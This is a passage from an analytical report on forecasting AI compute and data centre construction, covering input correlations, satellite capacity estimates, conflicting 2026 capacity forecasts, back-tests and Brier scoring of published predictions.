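Keeping unused chips and unused space for later reduces the loss. If builders can keep both, they install an average of 18.5 gigawatts over two years instead of 18. A model that leaves this out will therefore underestimate how much they install.

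Picking the lowest median among Epoch AI's four ceilings has the same problem. Power has the lowest, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but in some cases chips or data will set a lower limit. Treating the four ranges as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the lowest ceiling, roughly half as much. The ranges aren't independent, so the true difference is probably smaller.

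### Inputs that rise and fall together

In the example above, if chips and power have a correlation of ρ, an average of 9 + ρ gigawatts is installed. The average is 10 when the correlation is 1, because chips and power are always both low or both high and neither goes unused. It falls to 8 when the correlation is −1, because one of them is always low.

Chips and power probably rise together, because the same companies pay for both. Epoch AI therefore gave their growth rates a correlation of 0.5. It gave the amounts of text, images and video on the internet correlations of 0.7 with one another. A program can use these figures by drawing a set of correlated random numbers, one for each input, turning each into a percentile, and looking up the value at that percentile in the input's range.

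Two of the nine correlations that Epoch AI lists seem to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI argues that developers who are short of power or chips will compensate by training for longer. Training length should then correlate negatively with growth in power and chips, but the list gives +0.5 for both. If this is a mistake, it makes the range of results too wide, because it combines plentiful power with long runs and scarce power with short ones.

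In a rough calculation with only power (2 to 45 gigawatts) and the length of the run (two to nine months), the top of the 80 per cent range is about 60 times the bottom if the correlation between the two is +0.5, and about 15 times if it is −0.5. The calculation exaggerates the effect of the correlation, since growth is only one reason why the amount of power is uncertain.

Modelling a common cause is better than choosing a correlation. In the fuller model, a drop in investment reduces orders for both chips and power plants, so the two already move together. Adding a correlation of 0.5 would count the effect of investment twice. The modeller still needs correlations for causes outside the model, such as a shortage of electricians that delays both chip plants and data centres.

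### Inputs that can replace each other

Step 4 assumes that builders need chips, power and money in fixed proportions. That is reasonable within a year, but over longer periods they can often use more of one and less of another.

In the first year of the invented example, developers had $60 billion to spare but too little power. On-site gas equipment costs up to $2 billion per gigawatt of facility power, or about $3 billion per gigawatt of server power. At a total of $47 billion per gigawatt, the spare money would pay for another 1.3 gigawatts, so developers would install 11.3 gigawatts instead of 10. They would have had to order the equipment at least a year earlier, so a model should let a shortage affect orders immediately and capacity a year or more later.

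Developers can save power by choosing chips that do more work per watt, such as the B200 instead of the B300. They can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute each time the model works on a task. In *GATE*, multiplying the compute for a task by ι is worth as much as multiplying the training compute by:

ι^(1/m), with m between 1 and 2

If m is 2, using 100 times as much compute per task is worth 10 times as much training compute. But most techniques can shift only a factor of 10 to 100 in compute between training and use. Using more compute per task is also expensive when millions of people need the task done, because the developer pays for the extra compute each time.

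Even the data ceiling may depend partly on compute. A developer that runs out of human text can have an existing model write more. Epoch AI considers a new model that needs ten times the training compute of the old one. If the old model uses ten times as much compute as usual to write better text, producing each token takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute needed roughly doubles. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that doubling causes a six-month delay. But as of 2024 nobody had shown that this works for the largest training runs, and Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its estimate of the ceiling.

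### What moves the date most

An error in an input matters more if it compounds every year. If a forecaster is wrong about a fixed quantity by some factor, the date moves by:

years = log(factor) ÷ log(yearly growth of effective compute)

Suppose AGI needs a million times as much effective compute as the leading developer uses today. If the developer's training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and its algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and AGI is six years away. The table changes one assumption at a time. The starting values are again only illustrative.

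| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than expected | 3 years later |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2 years earlier |
| The developer's compute grows only twofold a year | 1.7 years later |
| The developer's compute doesn't grow for one year | 6 months later |
| The developer's share of world compute doubles | 4 months earlier |
| Chips reach 30% of their top speed in training instead of 40% | 6 weeks later |

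The third row assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the delay is more than four years. So the value of good chip data depends heavily on the equation in step 8.

The unknown threshold has the largest effect in this table. A hardware model can't reduce uncertainty about the threshold, but it can narrow the range of dates for a given threshold. Its author should publish the date ranges for individual thresholds as well as the overall range, so that readers who disagree about the threshold can still use the model.

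Changing one input at a time can also hide an input's importance. In the first invented year, another $100 billion makes no difference, but in the second it adds 0.4 gigawatts. A better test is to hold one input at its median, rerun the whole simulation and see how much the range of dates narrows. The program should also record which input was the limit in each year of each run. If power is the limit in 70 per cent of runs for 2028 and memory in 5 per cent, better data on power will improve the forecast more than better data on memory.

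These tests can also show which parts to leave out. METR warns that complex models can fit past data too closely. If varying an input across its whole plausible range changes the forecast date by only a few weeks, the model can use a fixed value for that input.

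## How can the model be tested against what is built?

A forecaster can check a hardware model's predictions of chip sales and new data centre capacity every few months. But checking capacity requires a reliable count of what has been added, and analysts' figures for 2026 differ by a factor of about two.

### What outsiders can observe

Few owners publish how much power their data centres use, so analysts estimate it from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how. Satellite images show when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install cooling equipment. As at Huawei's Horinger site, the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw:

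IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and from these estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in the building's permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Other estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had other evidence of a site's size, its cooling-based estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the size that evidence indicated. It had adjusted the method using some of the same evidence, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects four out of five IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it once mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside,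 which makes the method harder to apply to them.

Air permits list a site's backup generators, which can help estimate its power capacity because they often have enough capacity to run the whole site. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have too few generators to do so. Drones with thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is running.

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales provide a separate check on the model. They cover the whole world, but they don't show where the chips are or whether anyone has switched them on.

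Site data cover much less. Epoch AI estimated that its database included 26 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026. By November the estimate was 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78. Some of that increase came from finding sites that already existed, so a forecaster who subtracts an old total from a new one will overestimate construction. On Friday 27 November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On Monday 30 November, it listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts. The 600-megawatt increase came from changes to the database, not from construction over the weekend, and about 500 megawatts or more of it came from higher figures for two sites already listed, Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus.

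The same data centre also enters different counts at different times:

| Count | Main evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press releases, grid requests | The developer may have no land, power, customer or money |
| Under construction | Cleared land and new structures in satellite images | Work can stop, and the first phase may be a small part of the plan |
| Complete | Finished roofs, installed cooling equipment | The site may have no power |
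| Energised | Moving fans, heat, utility records | Some chips may arrive later |
| In use | Electricity consumption, company statements | Few owners publish this |

Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador as under construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images have shown no noticeable activity there for months. It says this is because Fermi has no tenant and can't raise the money without one. Another developer, Cloudburst, announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas but planned to open only 50 megawatts of it in 2026. Some public trackers listed all 1.2 gigawatts for that year, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

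A building can also look finished long before it works. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, and the first building's shell went up very quickly. But in mid-December only about 25 megawatts were running, because half of that building's chillers were not yet in place. SynMax, a firm that tracks construction by satellite, argues that buildings usually get power around the time they are completed. Project Jupiter is an exception, since it is nearly built but still has no power.

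Even an energised site rarely runs at full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, so the 20.4 gigawatts of facility power in its database would correspond to average use of about 12 to 16 gigawatts.

Some "observed" opening dates are partly assumptions. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after builders finish its roof, and uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. If a model also assumes 150 days, comparing the two sets of dates doesn't test that assumption. A forecaster should test construction times only on sites with direct evidence of operation.

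### How fast the largest site is growing

The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every ten months for IT power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so compute per watt at the record-holding sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. That is closer to the 40 per cent yearly efficiency gain in Epoch AI's guide to chips than to the 29 per cent. This is weak evidence, though, because companies that use different chips have held the records.

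The seven-month figure comes from only ten record-setting observations. Epoch AI fitted the trend 1,000 times, randomly varying the sites' sizes and opening dates within their likely errors, and most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

Extending the trend line to the end of November 2026 gives 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the latest estimate for Colossus 2. The record will probably fall behind the line next year. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but the line reaches 2.9 million by July 2027. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million in January 2028, would bring the record back to about 70 per cent of the line. A forecaster with a list of projects can anticipate this gap, which someone who only extends the trend might mistake for a general slowdown.

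### The dispute over 2026

In February, Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity planned for 2026 would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that the plans covered 140 projects and 16 gigawatts. Sims and others presented these as American projects, but Sightline Climate (2026) and Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) describe the capacity as global. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the American part at about 12 gigawatts. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the prediction in late July.

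Sightline's forecast is hard to reconcile with its own count of construction. It forecast that 30 to 50 per cent of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 would be late, which means 8 to 11 gigawatts would open that year. But in February it found only 5 gigawatts under construction, so 3 to 6 of the gigawatts it expected to open showed no sign of construction, and it gave a typical building time of 12 to 18 months. Either Sightline missed a lot of construction or its forecast was too optimistic.

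Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction. They found more than 5 gigawatts being built at just the two largest cloud companies. They also say that most of the projects Sightline considers at risk never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026, and their own model schedules such projects for 2028 or later. Sightline therefore counts a speculative project as late if it doesn't open in 2026, even though it is still on schedule in the SemiAnalysis model.

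They have weaker evidence that their own model is reliable. Their forecast of how much capacity large cloud companies will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 per cent in six months, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. They also claim to have correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, but they made that claim in June, by comparing their prediction with the company's own target.

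SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* disputes SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 gigawatts of new American capacity. According to SynMax, about 2 of those gigawatts were on uncleared sites, and several more would open on time only if builders beat the median construction time. SynMax says it has consistently predicted 14 to 16 gigawatts since January, but in April its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) put the likely total at around 10. Figures for planned capacity also vary by source. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, that developers had originally said would open in 2026.

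| Firm | Area | What it counts | Opened in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | World | Sites over 50 megawatts announced since January 2024 | Nearly 6 GW | 8–11 GW |
| SynMax | United States | Completed construction | About 11 GW | 14–16 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | United States | All data centres it thinks likely to open | – | 21 GW |

The Sightline figure for 2025 comes from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). It is about half of what SynMax counts in the United States alone, so Sightline must leave out many sites. Growth rates are therefore easier to compare than gigawatts. Sightline, the firm behind the headlines about delays, expected at least as much growth as SynMax. Its forecast for 2026 is 1.3 to 1.9 times its figure for 2025, and SynMax's is 1.3 to 1.5 times.

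A fourth count, by the property firm CBRE, seemed to show a decline. Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* gives CBRE's estimate that American capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later. CBRE's reports concentrate on eight established markets, while developers have been moving to places with more land, such as Texas and Louisiana. The decline may have been brief even in the established markets. According to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, Atlanta alone had 2.9 gigawatts under construction in the first half of 2026, 52 per cent more than a year earlier.

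Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell their data, so each benefits if customers distrust the others. Outsiders can't check their full project lists, and most developers don't publish the status of their projects. Latitude Media names QTS as a rare exception. About a quarter of the nearly 5 gigawatts that QTS had announced since January 2024 was still under construction after its promised date.

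The latest American total for 2026 seems to be SynMax's forecast of 14 to 16 gigawatts. None of the three firms appears to have published a count of what has opened in 2026.

### Wrong projects, nearly the right total

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* describes a back-test, a check against a past period using only what was known at its start. SynMax used a copy of its data frozen on 8 September 2025, which contained 168 projects, totalling 11 gigawatts, that the data firm IIR Energy expected to open by 30 June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts of this opened on time. But about 10 gigawatts opened in all, because projects SynMax added to its database after 8 September contributed 5.3.

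SynMax also compared IIR's dates with its own estimates of the earliest and median date on which each project could open.

| IIR's opening date | Projects | Capacity | Share of capacity that missed IIR's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% |
| Before the median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% |

Half of all listed capacity was late, so satellite images clearly helped SynMax identify the least realistic dates. But the test doesn't measure how accurate SynMax's own dates were, because it counts a success whenever a project SynMax doubted missed IIR's date, even if the project opened long before or after SynMax expected.

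Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The two parts of the total add up to 10.8 gigawatts, not 10. The three groups add up to 13 gigawatts, more than the whole list, so they must overlap. But the last group should consist of just the projects in the first two, and it has 100 projects while they have only 51. SynMax mentions a 90-day tolerance, which may account for the other 49.

SynMax describes the result at the median date as "near 50%", although its table gives 69 per cent. The lower figure may refer to the 49 extra projects, of which 24 were late. SynMax had published the results by 19 June, so it could have missed sites that opened in the last days of the period.

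SynMax calls the market's forecast "significantly off", which is true of individual projects, but the total of 11 gigawatts was only 2 to 10 per cent too high. The accuracy of that total weakens SynMax's case against the forecast of 21 gigawatts for 2026, which also comes from IIR. SynMax argues that 21 gigawatts could be right only if its own database were missing projects, and says it sees no evidence of that. But in the back-test, the database was missing about half of the capacity that opened. If IIR's total for 2026 is as accurate as its earlier one, 19 to 21 gigawatts will open.

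That may be too optimistic. The database has probably become more complete, and a project that SynMax discovers in the summer has less time to open by December. Still, a model that starts from a list of known projects needs a term for the others:

expected total = sum of (capacity × chance of opening on time) for listed projects + capacity of unlisted projects

In SynMax's back-test, the two terms were almost equal. A forecast that got every listed project right but left out the second term would have been 5.5 gigawatts, about half the true total. The size of the second term depends on how complete the list is and how far ahead the forecast looks, so estimating it requires several vintages of the list. In a slump, the second term could shrink while more of the listed projects ran late, so the two errors would no longer cancel.

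### Grading Epoch AI and AI 2027

In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted when five American sites would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. Its later data allow a rough check of those dates. The estimates below assume that each site's power grew in proportion to its compute. They convert IT power to facility power using a multiplier of 1.2 for Amazon, 1.4 for SpaceXAI and Oracle, and both for Microsoft and Meta, in line with Epoch AI's usual ratios. The early November figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

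| Site | Predicted month | Estimated facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 720 MW on 9 February, 1,050 MW on 23 March | One to seven weeks late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 670 MW on 6 April, 1,320 MW by early November | More than a month late |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 | 760–890 MW on 30 November | At least eight months late |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 810–950 MW on 30 November | At least six months late |
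| Oracle Abilene | July 2026 | 580 MW on 23 May, 1,150 MW by early November | Up to about three months late |

No site was clearly early. Epoch AI had described Fayetteville (now listed as Fairwater Atlanta) as a borderline case, so a full gigawatt may never have been planned there. Epoch AI did better with the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site. It predicted March 2026, and the site was running by 16 April. But it has since moved its forecast for completing the whole site from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

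A forecast's grade can depend on the day someone checks it. Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. This was 26 per cent too high according to Epoch's data of 27 November, but 5 per cent too low according to its data three days later. Forecasters should therefore record the version of the outcome data they used, and grade the forecast again some months later.

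Dean's chip forecast for AI 2027 was close at the end of 2025 and has stayed close. His growth rate implies about 28 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Chip designers had sold about 33 million by then, and about 26 million were probably running if chips enter service three months after sale. He expected about 40 million at the end of 2026. If output that year is 24 million to 33 million, designers will have sold 44 million to 53 million in total, and about 38 million to 43 million will be running. Dean's forecast is therefore somewhat low for sales and about right for chips in use, and each gap is less than four months' growth.

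Extending growth of 2.5-fold a year from March 2025 gives 31 million for mid-2026, which is closer to the sales figure than Dean's forecast is. The comparison is unfair to Dean because analysts estimated the 2.5-fold rate partly from chips sold after he published. A proper back-test would use only growth rates available in April 2025.

Dean's estimate for the leading developer matters more for an AGI date than his world total does. His figures imply 1.2 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million, so Dean's estimate was slightly low here too.

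Other published forecasts will also be easy to check. Cleanview expects American data centres that run on their own power plants to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. For Project Jupiter, Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029, while Epoch AI expects the whole site to be complete in 2028, so at least one of these two forecasts will be wrong.

### Scoring and updating

A date without a probability is hard to score, because nobody knows how surprised the forecaster should be when it passes. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the Brier score is:

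score = (p − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a site an 80 per cent chance of opening this year and another gives it 20 per cent. If it doesn't open, the first scores 0.64 and the second scores 0.04. If it does, the scores are reversed. Someone who says 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25.

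Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is q, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q. Nobody can avoid the second term, because even a perfect forecaster doesn't know which way the event will go.

Epoch AI gave no probabilities for the five gigawatt dates. Suppose a reader had given each site an 80 per cent chance of reaching a gigawatt no more than three months late. The forecast for New Carlisle, which did, scores 0.04, and those for Fayetteville and Prometheus, which didn't, score 0.64 each. The data don't show whether Colossus 2 and Abilene did, so the average score is between 0.28 and 0.52. Even 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 the reader would have scored by giving every site a 50 per cent chance. Five sites are too few to conclude much, but the result is a reason to use lower probabilities or later dates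 next time.

Forecasts of totals need a different score because they are ranges. For a range that should contain the actual total 80 per cent of the time, one standard score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the total falls outside it, and lower is better. If SynMax's 14 to 16 gigawatts is such a range and the total is 15, it scores 2, while a wider forecast of 12 to 20 scores 8. If the total is 17, SynMax's forecast scores 12 and the wider one still scores 8. A forecaster can use the same score to compare a hardware model with a trend extrapolation.

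After scoring, the modeller should adjust the inputs in proportion to the evidence. Suppose a model gives projects with approved power a 70 per cent chance of completion, and the modeller trusts that figure as much as a record of 14 completions in 20 projects. If developers complete only four of the next ten, the new estimate is (14 + 4) ÷ 30, or 60 per cent. But if a single governor's order stopped the other six, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than six, and the estimate should move less.

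Data on building times can also go out of date. SynMax found that the median building time for sites due in 2025 was five months shorter than in its earlier data. A model that still used the earlier times would predict too little new capacity, even if it had fitted past data perfectly.

Errors in the inputs can also be hard to see from the total alone. Because the count itself will have errors, a final figure of 17 or 18 gigawatts for 2026 would hardly show whether IIR's 21 or SynMax's 14 to 16 was closer. A modeller would learn much more from knowing which sites were late and whether they lacked chips, power or money, and so should grade each input as well as the total.

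### Why this can't confirm an AGI date

Two forecasters can use the same hardware model but disagree about how much effective compute AGI requires. They will then predict the same number of chips and gigawatts for 2027 but different dates for AGI. Even if the hardware prediction is exactly right, it gives no reason to prefer either date.

In a model where better AI brings in more revenue and revenue pays for more chips, construction is some evidence of capability. But investors can also build because they expect AI to improve, so even a construction boom is weak evidence that AI has improved.

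The link between compute and capability needs its own tests. Export rules would provide one if they halved a Chinese developer's compute growth for a year or two. If its models' time horizon kept growing at the old rate, and the developer wasn't just copying American models, that would count against the theory that horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth. Even a result in favour of the theory would apply only to the amounts of compute that developers have used so far, and AGI may need far more.

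### What to watch

A forecaster should decide what would count as a failure before the results arrive, because otherwise it is too easy to explain away a miss. The thresholds in this table are judgements, meant to be far enough from the forecasts that ordinary measurement errors wouldn't trigger them.

| Indicator | Assumption it tests | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold in a year | Sales grow about 2.5-fold a year | Less than 1.7-fold growth in 2027 |
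| Unsold high-bandwidth memory | Memory limits chip output through 2027 | Makers have plenty left over in 2027 while chip sales fall short |
| Chips still idle six months after sale | Power is not the tightest limit | More than a fifth of a year's chips are idle for lack of power |
| Compute per megawatt at new sites | Chips do 30–40% more work per watt each year | Less than 15% a year over two years |
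| Compute at the largest site | The record doubles every seven months | No site above 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028 |
| Opening dates of sites under construction with approved power | The median delay is three months | A median above nine months across at least 30 sites |
| New capacity missing from the list a year earlier | Unlisted projects make up for most delays | They add less than a quarter of the listed capacity |
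| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Investors keep paying for growth | Less spending in 2027 than in 2026 |
| Chinese imports plus Huawei's output | China gets about a tenth of new AI compute | More than a fifth in any year |
| Time horizon after a developer's compute slows | Horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth | Compute growth halves for 18 months and horizon growth doesn't slow |
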